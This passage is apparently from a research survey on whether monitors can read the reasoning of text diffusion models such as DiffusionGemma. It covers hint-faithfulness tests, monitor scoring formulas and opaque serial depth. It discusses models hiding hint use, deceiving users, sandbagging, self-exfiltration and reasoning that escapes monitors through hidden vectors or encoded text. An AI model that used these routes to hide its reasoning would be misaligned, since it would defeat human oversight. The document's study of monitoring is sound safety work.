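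Many tokens at late steps did not qualify under the top-8 rule. By then the model is usually almost certain of one token, so the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that these seven carry hidden reasoning. The threshold result makes this less likely, at least on the benchmarks they ran, because performance still matched the baseline even though the threshold removes all other tokens once the leading one has a probability above 0.97. Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that some of the tokens that did not qualify at early steps may still be readable, for instance as guesses at a different way of completing the sentence.

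### Two accounts of the performance loss

The informal follow-up that replaced DiffusionGemma's reasoning with random tokens also looked into why stricter limits on the vectors lower performance. Its experimenters found that the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. They then made the sampler more cautious:

| Setting | Default | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
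| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, start to end | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy budget per step | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With these settings, the loops mostly disappeared, and the model kept most of its accuracy even when each vector contained only the top token. The experimenters concluded that the earlier loss came mainly from the sampler, perhaps because the restricted vectors were unlike anything the model had seen in training.

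The two accounts are compatible. Under the default sampler, DiffusionGemma does as well as usual with eight candidates per position and worse with fewer, and the follow-up explains most of the loss below eight. But besides preventing loops, the cautious sampler accepts fewer tokens at a time and allows twice as many steps, so the model can read more of its own text before it fills in the rest. The model may therefore have used written tokens for some of the computation it does with the vectors under the default settings. The experiment shows that DiffusionGemma can solve these problems without its lower-ranked candidates, but not that it ignores them in ordinary use. Changing the three settings one at a time would help separate these explanations.

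### Tasks that use lower-ranked candidates

The same experimenters searched for tasks in which lower-ranked candidates do affect the result. In one, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it chose G and J. Partway through decoding, the experimenters added some probability to H in the first position while keeping G the most likely. One step later, the leading candidate for the second letter had changed from J to K, which is three places after H, so the model had computed an answer from a letter that was never its first choice.

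When they added several letters at once, the matching answers all became more likely at the same time, more often than chance would predict. They found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value tasks. Shifting a letter may be unusually easy on a blend of candidates, because a single operation on the vector could shift all of them by the same amount. The experiment also depended on an intervention, so it shows what the model can do with such candidates rather than what it normally does.

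In the palindrome case, the experimenters did not need to add candidates. Asked for a sentence whose words read the same in both directions, DiffusionGemma first drafted "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which fails. Meanwhile, the words of "All for one and one for all" gained probability as lower-ranked candidates and eventually replaced the draft. When the experimenters removed those words from the vectors before they became the top candidates, the switch did not happen.

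Paraphrasing the finished palindrome could not reveal the failed draft or the competition between the two sentences, because the text contains neither. Logging the leading candidates at each step would show both. In these cases the vectors held blends of ordinary words, and the experimenters found no sign of a code that people couldn't read. But the cases show why an unchanged benchmark average is limited evidence, since a restriction can change the answers to particular problems without changing the average. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question.

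An experimenter can combine the two checks by generating responses with the vectors restricted throughout, then rewording the finished reasoning and regenerating the answer. If accuracy holds under the restriction but falls after the rewording, the finished wording matters. If accuracy falls under the restriction, the model may need its other candidates, but the experimenter first has to rule out the sampler as the cause.

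### Blank positions as working space

Filler in an autoregressive model adds positions, but a value computed in a late layer still can't be fed back into an early one. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that on the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without filler, but were spread across more positions with it. In a diffusion model, extra blank positions on the canvas add parallel computation, as dots do, while extra denoising steps send the canvas through all the layers again. A filler test for diffusion models should vary the number of blank positions and the number of denoising steps separately.

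*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) provides direct evidence that masked models use blank positions. It uses the term "latent tokens" for positions that a model predicts at a given step but leaves blank. For example, when a model fills in one Sudoku cell, its provisional guesses for other empty cells can help.

To measure their contribution, they trained small masked models on puzzles, with and without the ability of masked positions to read one another:

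| Puzzle | Masked positions can read one another | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles with clues) | 96.9% | 71.5% |

These models were trained separately, so part of the gap may come from training. He and colleagues therefore also varied the number of latent tokens within a single trained model of ordinary English. As they added more, the perplexity of its text, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, fell from about 48 to 40. A standard masked model scored 36.5. But a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles showed no strong trend.

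Extra positions alone did not produce these gains. In an experiment on 36 × 36 Sudoku grids, He and colleagues gave a left-to-right model extra masked positions. Its results got worse as they added positions when they trained it to predict only the next token, but improved when they also trained it to predict the tokens at the masked positions. A mask is therefore a poor equivalent of a filler dot, because a diffusion model has learned to predict the token that belongs there.

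When a truncation test withholds reasoning by keeping it masked, the model can therefore still predict that reasoning and use the prediction. Results from the small puzzle models don't show how much LLaDA or Dream gains from this.

### A filler test for a canvas

A diffusion version of the filler test needs several conditions, each with different numbers of reasoning positions:

| Reasoning positions | What they can contribute to the answer |
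|---|---|
| Removed, or filled with padding | Nothing, or very little |
| Pinned dots | Parallel computation over meaningless text |
| Kept blank, with vectors at zero | The model's predictions for the reasoning, within a single pass |
| Kept blank, with vectors running (DiffusionGemma only) | The same predictions, carried from step to step |

"Blank" means a mask in LLaDA and a new random token at every step in DiffusionGemma. In each condition, the experimenter also keeps the answer blank, with its vectors at zero, until a chosen step, and then lets the model write it. The model writes nothing before that step, so extra steps do not change how many reasoning tokens it writes at once. Such a change usually complicates comparisons between step counts.

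The delay should not affect LLaDA's accuracy, because each pass over an unchanged canvas produces the same prediction. A change in accuracy would suggest an error in the setup. In DiffusionGemma, the random tokens vary from step to step, but with the vectors set to zero, the delay should still not affect accuracy on average.

If accuracy rises with the number of steps only when the vectors are turned on, DiffusionGemma is doing useful computation over several steps without showing it in the text. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler can help even when the blank positions cannot attend to the question, so the experimenter should repeat the run with that attention blocked. If the gain disappears, it probably came from computation on the question itself.

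The reasoning behind such a gain might still be readable. The vectors might contain the ordinary reasoning that the experimenter kept off the canvas, in which case the top predictions at the blank positions would show it. Restricting the vectors to those top predictions would test this. If the gain survives, one readable token per position is enough to account for it. If the gain disappears even with a cautious sampler, it depends on the lower-ranked candidates, and a monitor that reads only the top token at each step could miss part of the reasoning.

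## Monitor-detection tests

In a monitor-detection test, the experimenter changes the prompt, or picks a task with a known property, and lets the model respond normally. A monitor then reads the finished response and tries to infer the property. These tests transfer to diffusion models more easily than truncation, perturbation and paraphrase tests, which edit the model's reasoning and so risk having the diffusion decoder undo the edit. The experimenter doesn't need to hold any edited text fixed, and the procedure is the same whatever order the model wrote in.

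### Three types of test

Engels and colleagues tested DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on the open part of a test suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The suite contains intervention, process and outcome-property tests.

In an intervention test, the experimenter adds something to the prompt that may change the model's answer. One dataset appends a hint to graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The model answers with and without the hint, and the monitor must determine from the response whether the hint influenced the answer.

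A process test uses problems with only a few known solution methods. For competition problems from AIME, the monitor looks for evidence that the model applied one of the theorems a solution needs. A capable monitor might infer the theorem from the problem alone, so a control run should give it the problem without the response.

In an outcome-property test, the experimenters know something about the result by design. In the one open dataset of this type, they ask the model questions about a chart but remove the image. Any claim to have completed the task is therefore false, and the monitor should flag it.

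### Scoring hits and false alarms

These tests use a score called G-mean squared, which is sensitivity multiplied by specificity when the experimenters know which responses have the property. Sensitivity is the share the monitor flags among responses with the property, and specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among the rest. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 lies about the chart and 5 of 50 honest responses, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

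Intervention tests are harder to score because no one can observe what the model would have answered in the same run without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes this as a counterfactual target, which experimenters can only bound. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times with a hint that the answer is B, and 100 times without it:

| Prompt | Answer | Runs | Flagged as influenced by the hint |
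|---|---|---|---|
| With hint | B | 60 | 30 |
| With hint | Other | 40 | 4 |
| Without hint | B | 20 | 4 |
| Without hint | Other | 80 | 6 |

The hint raised the rate of B answers from 20% to 60%, so it caused at least 40 of the 60, or two thirds. The true number is higher if the hint also put the model off B in some runs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out a formula that expects a monitor to flag at least this share:

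$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{G-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of B answers with and without the hint. The monitor flags a share $s$ of the hinted runs that answer B. It leaves unflagged a share $n_1$ of the hinted runs with other answers and a share $n_0$ of all runs without a hint. In the table, $R$ is 0.67 and $s$ is 0.5, which makes the first factor 0.75. Both $n_1$ and $n_0$ are 0.9, so the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

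A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. But the formula doesn't measure whether the monitor flagged the right answers. A monitor that flagged 40 of the 60 B answers would get the maximum sensitivity score even if the model would have given 20 of those 40 without the hint.

The score is also unreliable when the hint has little effect. If the rate of B answers rises only from 20% to 22%, $R$ falls to 0.09, and the monitor gets a perfect score by flagging a tenth of the B answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore score only questions on which the hint made the hinted answer more common. They use 60% of each question's samples to select the questions and the rest to compute the score. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, exclude cases where the intervention changes fewer than 5% of answers.

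Other studies score similar tests differently, and scores from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses only the first factor, which would be 0.75 for the table. With that formula, a monitor that flagged every response would score 1. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports sensitivity alone for process tests.

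### Whether models admit to using hints

Hint-based faithfulness tests use the same kind of prompt but a simpler measure, how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint when the answer switches to the hinted option.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, none of them diffusion models, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was lowest for hints that appeal to consistency (35.5%) and hints that give the user's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

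A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answer text. A model could therefore pass or fail depending on which text the evaluator reads. The classification method also affects the measured rate. In an analysis Young cites, three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

Unlike G-mean squared, an acknowledgment rate does not account for false alarms, so a model that claimed to rely on every hint it saw would score 100%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that each of these tests is specific to one task or shortcut. A model that admits to following a user's suggestion may still conceal that it has memorised the answer.

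The main change for diffusion models is the need for repeated runs. When an autoregressive model always picks its most likely token, one run with the hint and one without can show whether the hint changed the answer. DiffusionGemma's decoding is random, so the experimenter should run each version many times, as in perturbation tests, and compare rates, as in the table above.

### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

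Engels and colleagues found the two models similarly monitorable on the six of twelve datasets that allowed a comparison. Their monitor read the whole response, including the reasoning and the final output.

| Type | Compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints on DAFT science and maths questions; hints on GPQA; hints in cipher on GPQA; the user's opinion that the author of an anecdote was in the wrong | Hints on AIME; demographic details in the user's stored memories; an anecdote retold as the user's own; the user's opinion that the author was not in the wrong; a threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge |
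| Process | Theorems needed for AIME problems; theorems needed for GPQA physics problems | None |
| Outcome-property | None | False claims about a missing chart |

The tests exclude five intervention datasets because at least one of the two models did not respond enough to the intervention, leaving the monitor too little to detect. They also exclude the chart dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, which leaves the monitor's sensitivity to lies undefined.

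The comparison therefore covers hints, one form of pressure from a user's opinion, and named theorems. It is still unknown whether a monitor would detect DiffusionGemma deceiving a user or deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge, behaviours closer to what safety monitoring is meant to catch.

Fine-tuning could restore some of the missing datasets. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, faced the same problem with small models that initially made little use of hints. One scored 55.5% on GSM8K without a hint and only 30.7% when the prompt included the correct answer. After they fine-tuned it on a mixture of hinted and ordinary questions, it scored 94.5% with the hint and about as well as before without it. They also saved checkpoints throughout training so they could compare models at similar rates of hint reliance. But a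 fine-tuned DiffusionGemma would no longer be the model a developer plans to release, so testing it could only supplement tests of the original.

A more serious limit is that the responses were long enough to span many canvases, so much of the reasoning was sequential, as it is in Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower.

DiffusionGemma also reasoned more briefly than Gemma 4 on every dataset. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for this because neither model lets developers set a thinking budget. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning probably lowered its scores. If so, DiffusionGemma may be more monitorable than Gemma 4 when their reasoning is equally long.

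Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that the size of this effect depends on the task. They trained three autoregressive models to reason more briefly, then tested two kinds of influence. Cues about a user's preferences remained detectable even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, with no score falling by more than 0.08. Scores fell further on medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. On these questions, the tightest length budget lowered every model's score by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

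The drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's. Absolute length predicted it poorly, since Olmo3-7B under the tightest budget scored 0.49 while a Qwen3-8B variant with shorter reasoning scored 0.83. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark that had influenced its answer, while Qwen3-4B more often presented the remark as agreeing with a clinical argument. A keyword search would count Qwen3-4B's version as an acknowledgment, although the reasoning misrepresents the remark's role.

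Similar scores also don't establish that two models are equally monitorable. If both score 0.70, each with a standard error of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.14 to +0.14, so one model could be substantially harder to monitor. To support a claim of equivalence, the experimenter has to choose an acceptable difference in advance and show that the whole interval is within it. In this example, a margin of 0.05 would require about eight times as many questions.

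### The digit that became "Gold"

Even if a monitor does equally well with finished text from both models, DiffusionGemma's text can leave out something the computation used. An example is Engels and colleagues' Fibonacci-like sequence, in which a final digit 3 has to become "Gold". Here is an invented version, starting from 5 and 8, in which each later term is the sum of the two before it:

| Stage | Canvas |
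|---|---|
| Early | 5, 8, 13, (noise), (noise) |
| Later | 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 |
| Finished | 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34 |

The model needs 13 to calculate both 21 and 34. In successful runs, DiffusionGemma replaced the 3 in 13 with "Gold" only after the following terms had stabilised. An autoregressive model would have to write "1Gold" before the next term, then either keep the value 13 in its internal activity or work it out again. Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do the task without a chain of thought.

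DiffusionGemma doesn't always succeed either. In some runs "Gold" stayed ranked second or third and never replaced the 3, possibly because a token is hard to replace once the model has assigned it a high probability.

A reader who knows the rule can recover the missing digit from the instruction or by adding 5 and 8. The example shows that finished text can omit a token the computation used, but this isn't evidence that a competent monitor would fail to follow DiffusionGemma's reasoning. The risk would be greater if a monitor could not work out the replaced token from the prompt or the surrounding text.

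Engels and colleagues infer from the order of the model's predictions that the 3 is causally necessary. A more direct check would be to pin "Gold" from the first step and set the self-conditioning vector at that position to zero. If the later terms came out wrong, the model probably needed the digit on the canvas. If they were still correct, it could calculate them another way.

### Task structure and access

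A model may become harder to monitor as more of its reasoning moves out of readable text. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with latent-reasoning models, which replace the chain of thought with a few continuous vectors. They compared these with a model that wrote out its reasoning and one that answered directly. All were versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Each prompt included the correct answer as a hint. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitors had access only to the hinted run. Some read text, and others were probes, small classifiers that used the model's internal activity as input.

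Monitorability depended more on the task and the monitor's level of access to the model than on whether the reasoning was written out. On arithmetic problems, written reasoning helped the monitor because it often didn't match the answer. For example, the working might lead to 50 while the model gave the hinted answer, 60. Written reasoning was less useful on commonsense questions because many arguments can support the same answer, which makes such a mismatch less likely.

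Probes that read the model's activations at the answer tokens were the most reliable across both tasks and every way of reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the hidden vectors into text and fine-tuned monitors to read it. These monitors matched the probes on arithmetic but still did worse on commonsense questions. The models were small and their reasoning was short, so the results may not hold for larger models.

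Diffusion decoding could weaken the arithmetic clue. If a hint leads the model to fill in its answer early, the model can then write working that fits that answer, as LLaDA sometimes did when Horvitz and colleagues supplied the answers. A monitor would then find no mismatch between the working and the answer. The decoding log might offer a different clue. If an answer settles at step 1 with the hint and at step 8 without it, the hint probably influenced the answer.

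Some evidence suggests that a diffusion model's intermediate states contain information that its final state lacks. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four diffusion models to detect unsafe prompts. On most of the models, probes that used every denoising step were more accurate than probes that used only the last. However, part of the gain may come from averaging many noisy readings. The probes also used hidden activations to classify prompts as harmful or not, so the result doesn't show that intermediate tokens would reveal more about a model's reasoning than the final text alone.

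### Testing within one canvas

Engels and colleagues propose tests that DiffusionGemma can solve in fewer than 256 tokens, so that the reasoning and answer share a canvas. They also suggest giving the monitor the leading intermediate tokens. One experiment can combine both proposals.

The tasks have to be short but difficult enough that the model benefits from written reasoning. Grade-school word problems are a reasonable start. The experimenter should measure accuracy with and without reasoning, and keep tasks where the difference is large. The set should include tasks where the working determines the answer, as in arithmetic, and tasks that allow several arguments for the same answer. For intervention tests, both models also have to respond to the hint.

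The experimenter then runs the same questions on Gemma 4 and on DiffusionGemma's weights in autoregressive mode. Comparing only the questions on which all three runs finish within 256 tokens keeps the lengths similar. The experimenter should also report how many questions this excludes.

The monitor judges every response under four conditions:

| What the monitor reads, besides the question | What the condition measures |
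|---|---|
| Final answer | How much the monitor can infer without any reasoning |
| Finished response | Monitorability in the usual sense |
| Finished response and intermediate tokens | What the denoising record adds |
| Finished response, repeated to the same total length | Whether reading more text changes the monitor's judgement |

The last condition controls for the length of the monitor's input. A full canvas that takes 12 steps produces 3,072 top predictions, twelve times as many tokens as the finished text, and a monitor might do better or worse because it has more to read. To match this length for Gemma 4, the experimenter can show the monitor the 12 most likely tokens at each of 256 positions. Without this comparison, access to more of the model's predictions could make diffusion look more transparent than it is.

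Most of those 3,072 predictions repeat earlier ones, so a list of changes would take less compute to read. In the invented sequence, one entry would record that the 3 in "13" became "Gold" at a given step. Engels and colleagues suggest filtering out tokens that are similar to the final ones, but this could remove an important change from one digit to another. Removing only exact repeats is safer. The log can also include lower-ranked candidates down to a probability of 0.03, since DiffusionGemma matched its usual benchmark scores when the self-conditioning vectors distinguished only candidates with at least that probability. Engels and colleagues warn that reading intermediate predictions at every step would make production monitors considerably more expensive.

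A monitor could save compute by reading the log only for difficult cases. Liu and colleagues' system does something similar with hidden activity. It counts the denoising steps at which a simple probe gives a borderline score, and passes the response to a more complex probe if the count is high. A separate test would be needed to show whether a high count also identifies responses whose text misleads a monitor.

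Results should appear separately for different lengths, both in tokens and relative to Gemma 4's reasoning on the same question. A second set of tasks that take several canvases then helps to identify the cause of any decline:

| Change from several canvases to one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models' scores fall equally | Short reasoning is harder to monitor |
| Only DiffusionGemma's score falls | Reasoning within a canvas is less visible in the finished text |
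| DiffusionGemma's score falls, but recovers with intermediate tokens | The missing evidence is in the denoising record |
| Neither score falls | The monitor can still infer these properties from short reasoning |

If only DiffusionGemma's score falls, repeating the test in its autoregressive mode can help show whether the decoding or the weights caused the drop. A high score in that mode would suggest that diffusion decoding was the cause.

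### Cheaper measures of the text

Running many interventions takes a lot of compute, so some researchers measure the reasoning text directly. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. They use difficult tasks and score only correct responses, so that confused reasoning on failed problems doesn't lower the scores.

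To check the scoring, Emmons and colleagues encoded some reasoning in formats such as Base64 and removed important steps from other samples, and the scores fell as expected. Five reasoning models then averaged 97% to nearly 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. With scores this close to the maximum, the measures could reveal a severe decline but might miss a small difference between two good models. The researchers describe them as a measure of default monitorability, which can't replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

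*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure. It combines whether a model acknowledges a cue in the prompt with verbosity, the share of the factors needed to solve a task that the model's reasoning mentions. To measure verbosity, several models list the factors, another merges the lists, and a judge checks which factors the reasoning mentions. The two results can differ, because a model may acknowledge the cue and still leave out most of the factors it needed to solve the task.

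The measure also uses cases that an ordinary hint test ignores. Models kept their correct answers despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many still failed to mention the cue. These omissions show how often a monitor would have no record of the cue, but they don't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, since the cue may have had no influence.

All of these measures can be applied unchanged to a diffusion model's finished text, but none can detect backfill. Suppose LLaDA writes "29" first and then fills in "6 × 4 = 24. 24 + 5 = 29." The explanation would get full marks for legibility, coverage and verbosity, the same as if the model had written it from left to right. A high coverage score shows that a reader could reach the answer from the text, regardless of how the model reached it.

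Simulatability comes closer to testing the model's behaviour. Lewis-Lim and colleagues give another model a question, the tested model's answer and sometimes its reasoning, and ask it to predict the tested model's answer to a similar question. If the accuracy of the predictions is $a_0$ without the reasoning and $a_1$ with it, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For the original Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, about 30% of the possible improvement. Training for shorter reasoning significantly reduced this gain in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models answered the same question less consistently, which limits how well any explanation can predict their answers.

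DiffusionGemma's random starting canvas could have the same effect. Before attributing a low gain to the model's reasoning, an experimenter should rerun each question several times and calculate how accurate a predictor would be if it always chose the model's most common answer. If this ceiling is higher for Gemma 4, part of the difference between the two models comes from Gemma 4's more consistent answers, and better explanations couldn't remove it.

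## How much computation can pass unread between readable states

Opaque serial depth can be calculated from a model's design alone, whereas the tests described so far need a trained model and a set of tasks. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable bottleneck, so it limits how much step-by-step work a model can do before some of it must take a readable form. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is about the same as its autoregressive baseline's if the states between its denoising steps count as readable, and almost 29 times as large if they don't.

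### Counting serial steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a neural network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or transforms one. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth counts only steps that must happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a circuit can add them in four pairs, then add the results in two pairs, then add the last two, for a depth of 3.

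Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Layer | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight, apply a nonlinear function | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights, sum four numbers, apply the function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights, sum four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
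| Whole network | | 9 |

Different circuits can compute the same function $f$, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits of a reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ ranges over the paths in each circuit. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table would give every function a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is practically impossible, so each published figure comes from a particular circuit that computes the function and is an upper bound on the minimum depth.

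A researcher measures opaque depth by marking which points in the computation count as readable and finding the longest path from one to the next. In an autoregressive model every token counts as readable, so the longest opaque path is one pass through the network, even if the response is thousands of tokens long. If a model instead fed its final hidden state back into its first layer for 1,000 steps without producing a token, its opaque depth would be about 1,000 times that of one pass.

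### From depth to visible reasoning

Suppose every practical-sized circuit for a task has a depth of at least 100,000, and a model can compute to a depth of at most 20,000 between one readable state and the next. The model then needs at least five stretches of computation, so its partial results must pass through readable states at least four times, where a monitor can look for them. This is a more precise form of Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial reasoning must go through the chain of thought. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that computers can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit. One is planning a sequence of actions in a standard mathematical model of decision-making.

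*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the argument to misbehaviour. A model that plans to launch an unauthorised copy of itself, or to behave well in training to gain power later, probably has to develop a strategy and revise it. If it can't do that much serial work in one pass, it has to work out part of the plan in its written reasoning.

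Nobody knows the minimum number of sequential steps needed for a task like sabotaging a research project. A task that people do in many sequential steps may take fewer if parts of it are done in parallel, as with adding eight numbers. A plan simple enough to compute in one pass need not appear in the text.

Even when computation passes through text, a reader may not understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide information in ordinary-looking text without detection, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to do so. Readable intermediate values also may not reveal the reasoning that connects them. If one denoising step yields "The answer is 8" and the next yields "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model's best guess changed but not why. Autoregressive reasoning usually explains such changes because it imitates the way people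 write out an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that text diffusion models could lose this property even at a similar opaque depth.

### DiffusionGemma's two depths

Engels and colleagues used an automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had released, and set the text length to 256,000 tokens for every model:

| Model | What counts as readable | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
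|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Prompt, output and the states between denoising steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Prompt and output only | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last two rows describe the same weights running the same computation. Their 26-fold difference comes entirely from whether the researcher labels the states between denoising steps as readable. The longest opaque path covers one step if those states are readable and all 48 if they are not.

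Decoding takes at most 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16, and Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the 48-step figure. If every step adds the same amount, the two bounds imply a depth of 12,435 per step plus a fixed 11,136. The fixed part would explain why 48 steps raise the total 26-fold rather than 48-fold. The depth would then be about 160,000 for 12 steps and 210,000 for 16, or 8 to 10 times the baseline. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth that a model reaches in practice the most important figure to track, though they also see value in the distribution. For DiffusionGemma, that maximum could be much higher than the usual depth, because a hard problem may need more steps than an average one.

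The ratios of 1.1 and 28.6 are imprecise because each compares two upper bounds. Both models contain many small subnetworks called experts and send each token to a few of them. The software sorts the tokens by expert and then restores their order, which saves time but contributes nothing to the reasoning. The calculator still counts this sorting, which probably helps explain why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of only 13,750. The sorting may inflate the bounds for the baseline and DiffusionGemma by different amounts, so the true ratios could be higher or lower.

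Absolute depth figures vary even more with the method. For the small model Gemma 3 1B, the calculator gives 5,728, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 by hand. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates and get 1,954. They recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model, calculated the same way.

DiffusionGemma's longest opaque path does not grow with each new canvas, because the model carries forward only the finished tokens, which count as readable, and the stored result of processing them.

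*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a design that lacks this reset. The model passes each token through the same layers up to 10 times. To save memory, it has only five storage slots per token, so the result of the sixth pass overwrites that of the first. The next token's first pass can then read the result of the previous token's sixth. Because information can keep moving from late passes to early ones, the opaque path grows with the length of the text, even though no token gets more than 10 passes.

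### Two standards for what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a state is readable. One is to check whether someone who sees it can answer questions about the model's reasoning, as monitorability tests do. The other is to check whether training pushed the state to resemble human writing. If it did, the state should mean roughly what it appears to mean, unless a strong incentive led it to mean something else.

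They count the intermediate outputs of typical text diffusion models as readable by the training criterion. During training, such a model takes one denoising step on a noisy passage and learns to match the original human text. They rank these outputs above a reasoning model's chain of thought, because reinforcement learning also pushes the chain of thought to be useful for getting the right answer. The ranking depends on training one step at a time. If a developer trained through several steps at once, the early outputs would also have to serve as useful inputs to the later steps, and might drift away from ordinary language.

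Engels and colleagues restricted DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors to a few candidate tokens, most of them recognisable, and benchmark scores held up. They relied on this result when they judged how much computation can pass unread between the model's readable states.

These experiments support the lower depth figure only for the restricted model. The released model passes its full vectors and may use the rest of their content on other tasks. A developer could remove this doubt by releasing the restricted version. Even then, the exact probabilities would pass from step to step, and a monitor that reads only the candidate words would not see whether "24" had a probability of 0.90 or 0.91. Rounding the probabilities and repeating the benchmarks would show whether such differences matter.

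Sheffield and colleagues use a rule instead. They call a point in the computation "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

1. Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. This includes code and images as well as prose.
2. The developer has not enlarged the set of possible outputs beyond the tokens that pre-training gave a meaning, apart from markers with a clear purpose such as "end of text".
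3. The developer has not modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden activity.

They also require that training not send gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, from later computation back through the point. Their version of opaque serial depth is the longest path that avoids all natural-language-rooted points.

Mixtures of tokens fail the second condition. A vector that is 90% "24" and 6% "26" corresponds to no token in the vocabulary, and no such input appeared when the model was trained to predict text. Sampling several tokens and adding their embeddings fails the third condition. DiffusionGemma adds its self-conditioning vectors to the embeddings of the canvas tokens, so even a version restricted to one candidate per position would probably fail.

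In their appendix, Sheffield and colleagues sort text diffusion models by what passes between steps. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and masks, so each denoising step starts and ends at a readable state, and their depth is no higher than that of comparable models. DiffusionGemma also passes vectors, which create a second path that bypasses text, so Sheffield and colleagues classify it as high-depth.

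| What passes from one step to the next | Google DeepMind's two papers | Redwood Research's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Reasoning that has become garbled in reinforcement learning | Doubtful | Readable |
| Tokens and masks, as in LLaDA and Dream | Readable | Readable |
| Probability-weighted mixtures of tokens | Readable, but possibly harder to use | Unreadable |
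| DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors | Largely readable, from experiments | Unreadable |
| Hidden states fed back in place of tokens | Depends on the training | Unreadable |

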